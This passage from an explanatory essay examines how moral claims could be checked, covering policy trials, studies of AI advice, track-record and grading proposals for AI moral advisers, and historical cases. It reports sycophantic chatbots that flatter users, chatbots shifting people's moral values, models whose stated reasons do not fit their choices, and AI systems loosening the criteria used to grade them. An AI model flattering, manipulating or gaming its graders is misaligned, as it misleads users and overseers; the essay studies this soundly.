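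Suppose a state randomly assigns 1,000 people with unpaid fines to the old rule and 1,000 to the new one, with these results after a year.

| Outcome per 1,000 people | Courts can jail them | Courts cannot jail them |
|---|---|---|
| People with jobs | 700 | 760 |
| Fines collected | $310,000 | $250,000 |

Researchers can check steps two and three as they would in any science. The standard error of the difference in employment is

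√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 1,000) ≈ 0.02,

or 2 percentage points, so a difference of 6 points is unlikely to be chance. Other researchers can inspect the records and repeat the trial elsewhere.

Step four needs a standard of value. The new rule left 60 more people employed and brought in $60,000 less, which is $1,000 per job. The trial can't show whether a job is worth that much. More generally, if a policy changes several outcomes by Δ₁, …, Δₖ, and a moral view gives them weights w₁, …, wₖ, the policy is better on that view when

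w₁Δ₁ + … + wₖΔₖ > 0.

A trial can estimate how much each outcome changes, but not how much weight each outcome should get. If every outcome had improved, the exact weights wouldn't matter to anyone who judged the policy by these outcomes alone. But some people would reject the whole calculation, such as a retributivist who thinks that anyone who ignores a court's sentence deserves punishment.

Philosophical Multicore's *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026) argues that learning more facts could eliminate almost all moral disagreements, because many disputes that seem to be about basic values depend on facts about consciousness or personal identity. But it also lists some claims that no investigation seems able to test, including that all beings' experiences matter equally, and these claims help determine how much weight each consequence gets.

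### Ways to choose a standard

One way to avoid choosing a disputed standard is to count only outcomes that nearly every moral view considers bad, such as early death, hunger and severe pain. If a reform left fewer people dead and made nobody worse off, people with very different principles could agree that the result was better. This works for some policies, but people can agree that pain is bad and still disagree about how much it matters or whose pain counts. If a trial of larger pens for pigs found fewer injuries and a 20% rise in the price of bacon, someone who thinks pigs' injuries don't matter would have no reason to change her mind.

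Another approach is to ask the people affected by a change whether they endorse it after living with it. Fuerstein notes that public support has often followed moral progress. The US Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, but massive opposition to desegregation faded only over many years. Support for same-sex marriage in the United States became widespread after victories in courts and legislatures. Fuerstein thinks people can learn things by acting on a new norm that they can't learn from argument, because acting on it changes their relationships and therefore how they respond to one another emotionally.

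But people adapt to the arrangements they live under. A woman whose society never let her study may stop wanting to and say she is content. If people raised under each of two systems prefer their own, their preference may show only which system they are used to. Asking people who have lived under both would be more informative, particularly if they prefer the same one regardless of which came first.

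Adaptation also makes continued disapproval stronger evidence than approval. If people eventually approved of 90% of good arrangements and 70% of bad ones, approval would multiply the odds that an arrangement is good by only about 1.3, while disapproval would cut those odds to a third. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

An AI system could also produce the endorsement itself. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then argued that acts a participant had rated below the middle of the nine-point scale were more immoral than the participant thought, and that acts rated above it were less so. The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 for the lower-rated acts and fell from 7.5 to 7.0 for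 the higher-rated ones. About two weeks later the averages were 4.7 and 6.8, so neither change had faded.

Extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people rate the same thing again, which could produce the same pattern, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. If the effect is real, a lasting moral change may reflect only the direction in which the chatbot pushed.

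A third approach is to judge a theory by its own standard, which avoids relying on a rival's values. A theory can seem to fail this test when aiming directly at its standard works badly, even if the standard is correct. After his depression, Mill concluded that people become happy by aiming at something other than happiness, but he remained a utilitarian and still judged conduct by whether it promoted happiness. This approach also favors theories that predict no benefits. If a moral code requires obedience for its own sake, a lack of benefits doesn't count against it.

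In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) suggests judging a moral change by how it came about. If people changed their norms through learning, for example by reducing their biases or trying new ways of living, she thinks we have reason to believe the change was progress. This avoids assuming that the new norms are better, but we still have to decide what counts as a bias. Giving less weight to people three centuries from now could be a bias or a reasonable priority. Anderson also thinks experiments are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected can take part, which future people and pigs can't do.

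### Trials of AI advice

Researchers have begun to measure what happens after people take advice from AI systems. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The advice group had lower well-being than the control group right after the conversation, but there was no clear difference at the follow-up.

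People who followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. The researchers assigned the conversations at random, but participants chose whether to follow the advice. People who were already motivated to change their lives may have been more likely both to follow it and to feel better.

The choice of comparison also matters. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, a 2025 trial, compared chatting with an AI system to writing in a journal and found that chatting improved people's momentary happiness.

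Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied a moral decision with real money. They asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The researchers would carry out the winner's decision. The final analysis included 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to another person, and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could have been due to chance, although people rated the AI system as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

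When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. But the amounts it suggested to participants averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The trial therefore didn't test the model's direct answer. Even if donations had risen, calling that an improvement would require a judgment about how much people should give.

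What people say after talking to an AI system can also differ from what they do. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, invited Reddit users who had posted abusive comments to talk with chatbots designed to change their behavior. In a field experiment with 893 people, some expressed remorse or a wish to change, but the chatbots made no significant difference to abusive behavior over the next month. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that flattering AI responses made people 10% to 28% less willing to repair a conflict, but it measured intentions, and the Reddit result suggests that conduct may not change as much.

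People may also like an adviser that makes their lives slightly worse. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who talked regularly to a chatbot that affirmed their views found the conversations more helpful than those who used a neutral chatbot. But they were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did. The effect is small, but it shows how users' approval can conflict with another outcome they care about.

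These trials tested conversations with AI systems, not disputed moral claims. None assigned one group to live by a principle that most people reject and another to live by the familiar one, and most followed people for only a few weeks. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) note that the effects of personalized AI systems on users' relationships and views of themselves remain largely unexamined.

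### Results in life and results in a game

A Go program can play many games in a day, and losing one harms nobody. The trial of unpaid fines takes a year, and the effects of a change like emancipation can take decades to appear. A failed moral experiment also hurts people, so researchers can't, for example, randomly assign people to slavery to see how they fare.

There are also far fewer independent trials. Suppose the state has to apply each rule to ten whole towns of 100 people. Neighbors share employers and courts, so their outcomes may have a correlation of 0.05. By the formula for the effective number of reasoners, 100 people in one town provide as much evidence as about 17 independent people, and the 1,000 people under each rule count as about 168. The standard error rises from 2 points to 4.8, so the same 6-point difference in employment could easily be due to chance. When a whole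 country changes its laws, there may be only one trial.

Researchers can replay a game position and change only one move, but a country that adopts a moral reform keeps changing in other ways. Britain was industrializing when it ended slavery, so its later prosperity doesn't show how emancipation alone would have affected the economy.

A good trial can give a fairly definite answer about what happens when people act on a moral claim, and its measurements can be independent of opinion. Whether the result is better remains a matter of opinion, without a similarly definite answer, unless people already agree on a standard. A constructivist who defines correctness by what informed people would accept after living under a principle could treat their lasting endorsement as nearly settling whether the principle is correct. She would still have to determine whether they accept it because they are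 informed or because they have grown used to it.

A developer can also game a test of consequences by choosing a favorable outcome after seeing the data, or by stopping measurement before the harm appears. Publishing the measures and the length of the trial in advance prevents this, but an AI system can still raise the chosen score without improving people's lives. For example, judging a system by its users' approval rewards flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the one that affirmed their views.

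Still, consequences can vindicate a rejected moral claim when its critics rely on a false prediction. People who said that freed workers would do no more than survive were wrong, whether or not they admitted it, just as commentators could be wrong about move 37. But someone who opposes the new rule on fines because he thinks $1,000 is too much to pay for each job has made no false prediction, so he can accept every result of the trial and still oppose the rule.

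## Trusting a reasoner for its record and the quality of its reasoning

A trial can show that a new rule on unpaid fines costs $1,000 per job, but not whether a job is worth that much. Someone who can't settle the question herself might ask an adviser who usually gets such questions right. Similarly, Go professionals study a program's moves, even ones they don't understand, because it keeps winning. Both trust the reasoner instead of testing each claim, and they could base that trust on its record of correct answers or on how well it reasons.

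### Recognizing a moral expert

People with no training in meteorology can tell whether a weather app is reliable by going outside to see if it's raining. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the philosopher Sarah McGrath discussed with them what could serve as a similar check in ethics. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, reach different verdicts. A listener has to use her own moral judgment to decide which is more reliable, so she has no independent check.

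The people who most need moral experts have the most trouble finding them, because people with terrible moral judgment tend to choose advisers who share it. Navigation is different, since even someone with a terrible sense of direction can tell whose directions got him to the station.

McGrath also describes a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but believes it is wrong because his wife says so, although she knows no more about farming than he does. This seems odder than trusting her about which road to take. McGrath presents such cases as a puzzle in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), because if there are moral facts, some people should know more of them than others, and deferring to those people should be normal. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that the oddness comes from deferring to an equal, which is suspicious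 in any subject. An AI system might be much better at ethics than its users, but they would need some kind of record to know that.

McGrath suggests that if you and I have often disagreed and I have usually come around to your view, I have some reason to trust you where we still disagree. An AI system could build a record like this with one person in a few months. But if it talked her into changing her mind, the record may show only that the system is persuasive.

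Pierson and Gibert asked about reformers who were ahead of their time, such as Jeremy Bentham on animals and John Stuart Mill on women. Both were utilitarians, and McGrath agreed that this counts in favor of utilitarianism, though she would want to compare the records of Kantians and others. Reformers get credit in such a record only for views that people now accept.

Singer proposed that a moral expert reasons logically, understands moral concepts, knows the main ethical theories and the relevant facts, and has time to reflect. McGrath replies that an undergraduate who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify, and that professors who meet the criteria very well still disagree. If two professors give opposite answers to half of a set of yes-or-no questions, only one can be right on each of those questions, so their average accuracy on the whole set is at most 75%.

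*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries, reports that the vast majority nonetheless believe moral expertise exists, though they disagree about what it consists of.

Copying a recognized expert doesn't solve the problem either. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from one medical ethicist's verdicts. The program needed a definite answer for every training case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it could predict what its trainer would advise.

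The philosopher Dien Ho thinks disagreement about theory doesn't rule out expertise. Quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible, yet people still regard physicists as experts. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, replies that physicists can tolerate rival theories when those theories agree about the observations. The closest thing to observations in ethics is people's judgments about particular cases, and people consult a moral expert when those judgments are in dispute. Cholbi also argues that a moral expert has to explain why a verdict is right. People can trust a Go program that doesn't explain its moves because it wins, but they would have no other grounds for trusting an AI system that gave moral verdicts without reasons.

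### Shulman's proposal

Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, has proposed choosing a moral adviser by its record in other subjects. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog for the research organization Forethought, describes how this would work. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to form beliefs in different ways. One might rely on intuitions about particular cases and another on general principles, or one might give more weight than another to the simplicity of its theories. Researchers would find out which system did best in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask it the moral questions.

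In an interview with the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Shulman gave examples of rules that such systems might follow. One is to ask whether you would judge a dispute the same way if the sides were swapped, and another is to state a hypothesis before looking at the data. He said that about half the studies in prestigious journals may fail to replicate, while studies that journals accept before the results are in replicate about as often as their statistics imply. This difference is good evidence that a rule of reasoning can improve accuracy.

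Shulman wants the rulebook to be short, since a long enough one could contain someone's preferred answer to every question. He would also train a system to deceive people while following the rules, and keep strengthening the rules until the deception failed.

Researchers could test AI systems on harder questions by giving them only what people knew in 1900 and seeing whether they predict quantum mechanics. But there are few independent historical tests of this kind. For example, correcting a system's predictions about quantum mechanics also gives it clues about whether nuclear weapons are possible.

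Mathematics has no such shortage. AI systems now prove conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and computers can check the proofs. The record Shulman wanted therefore already exists, at least in mathematics, but it is unclear whether that record is evidence of good judgment in ethics.

A system's excellent record in other areas is probably a reason to trust it on some moral questions. When a moral view rests on a bad inference or a false prediction, such a system is more likely to catch the mistake. Shulman recalls people who argued that women should be barred from a profession because women didn't want to enter it. A careful reasoner would notice that if women didn't want to enter it, the ban would be unnecessary.

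### Letting each generation grade the next

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes an "escalating ladder" of graders. Philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, whether or not the philosophers agree with the conclusions. Developers would use the grades to train better systems, which would then grade their successors, and so on. The plan assumes that people can recognize better philosophy than they can produce, just as a reader can see that Derek Parfit's work is very good without being able to match it.

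A commenter on Forethought's website replied that this was "not at all obvious". The assumption is safe in mathematics, where a student can check a proof she could never have found. But philosophers who admire Parfit's work still disagree about whether he was right.

Graders can also reward the wrong quality. Suppose 100 candidate systems vary equally, and independently, in how well they reason and how polished their prose is. If the graders unknowingly give both qualities equal weight, the top system will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in each. If they graded only reasoning, the top system would on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in reasoning. If the polished winner becomes the next grader and gives higher grades to work like its own, polish may count for even more in the next round.

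Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several lines of graders as a safeguard and trusting the conclusions they converge on, though the lines could share errors. The essay also concedes that they might never converge, because an ideal Kantian may reason no better or worse than an ideal utilitarian.

### Grading moral reasoning with rubrics

For *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in AI models, 53 philosophy experts wrote 23,018 criteria for judging how well a model reasons about 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might be that the model identifies everyone affected by a decision. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and an AI judge decides whether the model's reasoning meets it. A model gets a perfect score if it meets every positively weighted criterion and no negatively weighted ones.

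To check that the rubrics didn't favor one side, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite courses of action in 30 cases. The two sets had average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be chance. This makes the test fair, but it also means a high grade can't show which course of action is right. The same problem would arise with the Kantian and the utilitarian in the essay.

The researchers also compared the models' scores with the same models' results on tests of mathematics, coding, general reasoning and user preference. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, and the researchers concluded that success on these tests doesn't predict moral reasoning. This is only weak evidence against Shulman's proposal because the study covered just 14 models. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.67.

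The results also depend on which text the judge reads. These scores were for the models' thinking before they answered, or for summaries of it when companies kept the original private. Gemini 2.5 Pro, known for its success in mathematics and coding, met only 26.9% of the criteria about weighing moral considerations against one another, the lowest share of any model. But it came first when Zhu and Lazar (2026) scored the final answers of 13 models in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*

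Zhu and Lazar argue that the rubrics made models look worse than they were. Many criteria required specific wording or several things at once, although the benchmark's instructions said that each should cover one aspect and suit most good answers. GPT-5.4 rewrote 44% of the criteria in more general terms, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

They also had models write a rubric for each dilemma, as the experts had done. Rubrics by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the content of the experts' rubrics. Rubrics by four small models covered 81% to 86%, even though those models' answers to the dilemmas had scored below 60.

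This is good evidence that models can list most of the considerations philosophers think important. It is less encouraging for using grades to find the best reasoner. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, higher than several much larger models. AI systems had also loosened the criteria used to grade AI systems, which is an early step up the ladder that Bentham's Bulldog describes. The old criteria may well have been too strict, but without an independent check it is hard to tell whether the new ones are better or just easier to meet.

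High grades might also reflect imitation. Libert and colleagues discuss what Julia Haas and others call the "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that 13 models of various sizes overwhelmingly used the language of the highest stages of moral development, which are based on universal principles and which few people reach. Some of the models gave reasons that didn't fit their choices.

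Follow-up questions can help expose imitation. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), models gave verdicts on 200 ambiguous dilemmas and then faced critical questions suited to the type of argument they had used. A model that argued from an analogy, for instance, might be asked whether the two cases differ in an important way. The score depends on how well the model defends its verdict, whatever the verdict is. This should catch a model that only repeats phrases, but a skilled defender of a false view could still do well.

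### Being rated wise and being right

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate moral judgments without saying who had written them. The participants rated GPT-4's judgments above those written by people. However, the human judgments came from undergraduates, and a reply called *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes the preference to writing style.

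In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a tougher opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. According to Scientific American, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that GPT-4o may have seen some of the columns in training.

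Meincke and colleagues ran their own comparison with 20 of Appiah's columns published after GPT-4's release. They gave GPT-4 one of his replies to imitate so that style would matter less. The raters included scholars, clergy, business students and members of the public, and none knew who had written which advice. On average, they rated the two sets of advice about equally useful. When they had to choose, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The scholars and clergy picked it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

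In a second experiment with 642 people, 72.6% of participants said they would rather get advice from a human expert when they had seen only the dilemmas. Among people who read both pieces of advice with their sources labeled, 53.2% preferred the human's, compared with 46.3% of those who read them without labels. People's reactions to moral advice thus depend partly on who they think wrote it.

These studies show that people like the advice, but even when people rate it as correct, that is still their opinion. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers who found that models' moral answers could change with the wording of the question, warned PsyPost's readers that advice can seem compelling without being sound. Someone who reads a single fluent answer can't tell whether the model would have said the opposite if she had phrased her question differently.

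An adviser with a real moral insight might score badly, for example by telling people that something they do every day is seriously wrong.

### Starting points that success elsewhere doesn't check

Shulman's proposal is weakest where a moral conclusion depends on starting intuitions. Suppose two AI systems reason the same way, except that one starts from the judgment that all suffering matters equally and the other from the judgment that only human suffering matters. They prove the same theorems and make the same forecasts, including forecasts of how much pigs will suffer on a new kind of farm. Their identical records can't show which system is right about whether the pigs' suffering matters.

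Let *g* be the chance that a system's starting moral judgments are right, and *q* the chance that it reasons correctly from them. If we ignore mistakes that happen to cancel out, the chance that its conclusion is right is

P(right) = *g* × *q*.

If *g* is 30% and *q* is 60%, the conclusion has an 18% chance of being right. Raising *q* to 99% increases that to about 30%. Better reasoning can't raise the chance above *g*, so an excellent record in mathematics makes a system trustworthy on such questions only if the record is also evidence of good starting judgments.

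Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges this problem but thinks superintelligent systems might have better intuitions than people. Many human intuitions go wrong because of biases, such as neglecting how large a problem is, and a superintelligent system probably wouldn't have those biases. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that people acquired some philosophical knowledge by becoming intelligent, even though evolution never selected them for it, so AI systems could too.

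The argument from evolution works only if people's moral intuitions are fairly reliable, which skeptics deny. The argument about bias is stronger, but it doesn't cover every disagreement. For example, someone who refuses to kill one person to save five knows that five is more than one, so treating her refusal as a bias assumes that she is wrong.

Making models more capable might also shift their moral intuitions in one direction, whether or not it is the right one. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. The researchers wonder whether logically stronger models tend toward utilitarian reasoning because respect for rights is harder to put into a calculation, though they also suggest that developers' views may have played a part. If the first explanation is right, choosing the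 system with the best record in mathematics could favor utilitarianism even if it is false.

The reader who questioned the ladder also argued that we can have good evidence for claims we can't check directly. Astronomers are confident that stars still exist after they pass beyond the edge of the observable universe, because well-tested physics implies that nothing special happens there. The reader thinks the same is true of ethics. But astronomers can test the laws that apply to those distant stars by observing nearby ones, while no known law connects skill at proving theorems with correct judgments about whose suffering matters.

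Researchers could also test the systems on moral questions whose answers people are confident about, an idea raised in the same discussion. This would rule out a system that approved of killing people at random. But both systems in the pig example could pass if the test covered only questions everyone agrees on and the systems differed only on disputed ones.

Constructivists think a procedure determines which moral claims are correct, and a better reasoner should be better at following it. This gives them more reason to trust a system's record in other subjects. But if the procedure starts from people's values, the system has to start from them too, and success in mathematics doesn't show that it does.

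### What each signal offers in place of a win

A record in other subjects and a grade for moral reasoning fall short of a win in different ways.

| Property of a win | Record in other subjects | Grade for moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from opinion | Yes, where facts or proofs settle the answers | No, because graders choose and apply the criteria |
| A definite verdict | Yes, but about those subjects only | A definite score, but opposite conclusions can earn the same one |
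| Cheap repetition | Yes in mathematics, but long-term forecasts offer few independent trials | Yes with AI judges, though philosophers are slow and expensive |
| Power to vindicate a rejected claim | Only if good judgment carries over to ethics | Weak, because a good argument can have a false conclusion |
| Resistance to gaming | Strong for new problems with machine-checked answers | Weak, because style, length and imitation can raise scores |

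A developer can still exploit a genuine record. She could build ten systems that are equally good at mathematics but start from different moral judgments, ask all ten about pigs, and publish only the answer she likes. That system's record in mathematics would be real, but it wouldn't support its answer over the other nine.

If a system with an outstanding record in mathematics makes a moral claim that ethicists reject, the ethicists have good reason to examine its argument. They may find a mistake in their own reasoning that they can confirm for themselves. If they find none, and the dispute comes down to a starting judgment, they can reasonably refuse to defer. Their situation differs from that of the commentators who doubted move 37, because that program had a record in Go, the same field as the move they doubted.

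## Combining the signals and trying them on past moral changes

No single signal verifies a moral claim, but several might support the same claim. Bentham's Bulldog suggests using a variety of methods to get moral answers from AI systems and trusting the answers on which very different methods converge. That convergence is weaker evidence if the methods could all be wrong for the same reason.

### Adding up weak evidence

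Suppose a moral claim starts with a 1-in-20 chance of being correct, or odds of 1 to 19. Four signals favor it, and each is three times as likely to favor a correct claim as an incorrect one. If the signals are independent, they multiply the odds by 3⁴ = 81, which gives odds of 81 to 19, or an 81% chance. If all four reflect one shared source, only one of them counts, and the odds become 3 to 19, or about a 14% chance.

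Usually nobody knows which of these is true. Suppose each signal favors 60% of correct claims and 20% of incorrect ones, and let *c* be the chance that all four merely reflect the same source. When all four favor a claim, they multiply its odds by

(0.6*c* + 0.6⁴(1 − *c*)) / (0.2*c* + 0.2⁴(1 − *c*)).

| Chance that the four signals share one source | Chance that the claim is correct |
|---|---|
| 0% | 81% |
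| 1% | 66% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% | 14% |

If there is even a 10% chance that the four signals share a source, the probability that a claim passing all four is correct falls from 81% to 30%. An incorrect claim passes four independent signals once in 625 tries but passes four signals that share a source once in five, so most of the incorrect claims that pass all four do so because of a shared source.

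A signal that doesn't favor a claim is also evidence, and with these rates it halves the odds that the claim is correct. If three independent signals favor the claim and the fourth doesn't, the claim has a 42% chance of being correct, but a developer who leaves out the fourth signal can report 59%.

### What the signals share

Most of the signals rely on people's moral judgments at some stage. If people are wrong to think that pigs' suffering matters very little, that mistake can affect the starting judgments for reflective equilibrium, the answer key for held-out cases, the text that AI systems learned from, and the beliefs of a debate judge. The mistaken claim could then pass four tests because the same mistake affected all of them.

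Adding machine-checked proofs or measurements of a policy's effects makes a combination of signals more independent, but these provide the least information about disputed values.

### Testing a signal on history

The rates of 60% and 20% are invented. A tester could try to estimate the real rates with a *back-test*, which applies a method to old evidence and compares the result with what came later, as investors do with trading rules. For a moral signal, the tester would choose claims that people disputed at some date, apply the signal using only the evidence available then, and check whether it favors the claims people now accept.

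Philosophical Multicore points out that we have no theory of what makes a moral argument good. A back-test might show that some kinds of evidence tend to favor the right side even if nobody can explain why.

The tester has to include claims that once looked promising but that people now reject, since a signal that favored every proposed reform would otherwise get a perfect score. Suppose a signal favors 12 of 20 claims that people later accepted and 4 of 20 that they later rejected. The signal is then an estimated three times as likely to favor an accepted claim as a rejected one, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1.2 to 7.7. There may not be 40 independent historical cases to test, because many reforms shared supporters and arguments. Many American campaigners for women's rights, for example, had started out as abolitionists.

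The tester also needs to know when opinion changed. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to estimate this from how people used words in different periods, and applies it to concepts such as slavery and democracy.

### Bentham's unpublished essay

Around 1785, when English courts could hang men for having sex with each other, Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that the law should not punish them at all. The essay, *Offences Against One's Self*, first appeared in print in 1978.

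Bentham asked whether the act did any *mischief*, by which he meant reducing happiness. Sverdlik (2024) explains Bentham's categories in *Bentham's Project of Applied Ethics, c.1780*. Primary mischief falls on the victim and the people close to her. Secondary mischief reaches the wider community, either as alarm, the fear of becoming a victim, or as danger, the actual chance of harm. Bentham found no mischief of either kind, because both partners were willing, nobody else had anything to fear, and anyone who followed their example would be taking up a harmless practice.

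He then answered the usual objections. Montesquieu had written that the practice weakened men. Bentham replied that it was common among the ancient Greeks and Romans, whose soldiers were famously tough. Voltaire had said it would destroy the human race if it became general. Bentham answered that the food supply limits population, and that men need less than a hundredth of their sexual capacity to maintain the population. He added that celibacy would end the human race if everyone practiced it, so anyone who would burn men for endangering the population should roast monks over a slow fire.

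That last argument is a consistency check. The law's defenders failed it if they relied on the population argument while tolerating celibacy, whereas Bentham's own position passed. The result of a coherence check depends on which beliefs it starts from. Bentham's conclusion fitted the principle of utility but clashed with judgments that nearly everyone around him held firmly. He seems to have felt the clash too, since he called the acts "abominations" while arguing that they harmed nobody.

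Bentham would have done badly on a prediction test scored against his contemporaries' judgments. The New Republic's *Homophobia in England, 19th-century* reports that hostility drove even William Beckford, the richest man in England, into exile. Bentham wrote that all European nations punished sex between men severely, so he would also have failed a test of agreement. But that test would have been biased. Schofield (2014), the director of University College London's Bentham Project, reports that Bentham didn't dare publish because he thought doing so would ruin his reputation, and anyone who privately agreed with him had the same reason to keep quiet.

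There was no public debate, for the same reason. In 1785 Bentham was 37 and had published little, so his track record couldn't have provided much evidence either. The evidence about consequences supported him, but it came from ancient armies and was much weaker than a controlled comparison. Better evidence began to accumulate after 1791, when France stopped punishing sodomy.

### Compulsory sterilization

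Supporters of *eugenics* wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children. In the early twentieth century they included many leading scientists, doctors and judges. More than 30 US states eventually passed laws that allowed sterilization without consent, and doctors sterilized more than 60,000 people under them. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one and let the state sterilize Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had classified as feebleminded.

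The claim that a state may forcibly sterilize people would have done well on most of the signals. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes defended it by appealing to coherence. He wrote that the country could ask its best citizens to die in war, so it could ask for a smaller sacrifice from people who drained its strength, and that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover sterilization. Buck's side objected that the law was inconsistent because it applied only to people in institutions. Holmes answered that the state was applying the law to as many people as it could, and that releasing those it had sterilized would make room for others, which meant the state could fix the inconsistency by sterilizing more people.

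Many educated people would have agreed with the verdict. Eugenics had supporters among socialists and conservatives, in Britain, Germany and Scandinavia as well as the United States. These supporters relied on the same mistaken ideas about heredity and often shared a low opinion of poor and disabled people, so their starting points were less different than they looked. The Catholic Church and some geneticists objected.

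Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who founded much of modern statistics, were both committed eugenicists. Their success in statistics makes them a difficult case for Carl Shulman's proposal to choose moral advisers by their success on questions with checkable answers.

The claim also survived adversarial argument in three courts. But a debate is a poor test if one side isn't trying to win, and the historian Paul Lombardo later found that Buck's lawyer was a friend of the officials who wanted to sterilize her, and that he called no witnesses on her behalf.

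Consequences gave the clearest warning. Many eugenicists thought that feeblemindedness came from a single recessive gene, which a child must inherit from both parents to have the condition. If the gene makes up a share *q*₀ of the copies in the population, *q*₀² of people have the condition. If none of them has children, the gene's share after *n* generations is

*q*ₙ = *q*₀ / (1 + *n* *q*₀).

In 1917, ten years before the ruling, the geneticist Reginald Punnett worked out how slow this would be. Reducing the condition from 1 person in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would take 22 generations, and reducing it to 1 in 10,000 would take 90. A eugenicist could reply that the 17% reduction expected in the first generation alone was worth having. Whether it justified the sterilizations depended on how much the people sterilized counted. The diagnoses were also unreliable. Experts had said that Buck's baby daughter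 was feebleminded, but she later made her school's honor roll.

### The two cases side by side

| Signal | Bentham's claim, 1785 | Compulsory sterilization, 1927 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Pass | Pass, if the state extends the law |
| Coherence | Depends on the starting judgments | Pass |
| Contemporaries' judgments | Fail | Pass among most officials and experts |
| Agreement | Fail | Pass |
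| Debate | None held | Pass, with a weak opponent |
| Consequences | Pass | Fail, if the people sterilized count |
| The reasoner's record | Too short to judge | Pass |

Someone who treated these signals as independent and used the invented rates of 60% and 20% would have badly misjudged both cases. Starting from a 1-in-20 chance, Bentham's claim would rise to only 11% with two passes and two failures, while the case for compulsory sterilization would rise to 95% with six passes and one failure.

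Consequences were the only signal that clearly favored today's accepted answer both times. A prediction of what people would judge after longer reflection would also have favored it, but a tester in 1785 would have had to wait for the result until 1967, when England and Wales decriminalized sex between men.

These are only two cases, and anyone who fills in the table today knows how both turned out. That knowledge can affect the entries, especially the "pass" for Bentham's evidence from ancient armies.

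### Models that know only the past

Unlike a historian, a language model can be trained without learning what happened later. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Owain Evans proposes training models only on text from before a given date, then testing whether they can forecast later events or reinvent later ideas. He lists three sources of the high-quality examples this work needs: people's evaluations, algorithms such as the rules that determined whether AlphaGo had won, and historical data. Ethics has no such algorithm, so historical data is an attractive source.

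In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to moral change. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. For each of nine centuries they fine-tuned two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, which gave them 18 models to stand in for people of the past. They summarized each model's values as 19 numbers, based on its answers to thousands of moral questions.

In PG-Predict, one of the tests by Qiu and colleagues, a training method receives the preferences of one century after another and uses them to adjust an AI system. The system scores higher the closer its values are to those of later centuries. Some methods followed each century's preferences, while others extrapolated the trend into the future. With one training technique, the best method that followed preferences scored 31.7 and the best that extrapolated scored 31.3. With another technique, the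 scores were 23.3 and 29.5. Extrapolating therefore helped only with the second technique, and the researchers call their results exploratory.

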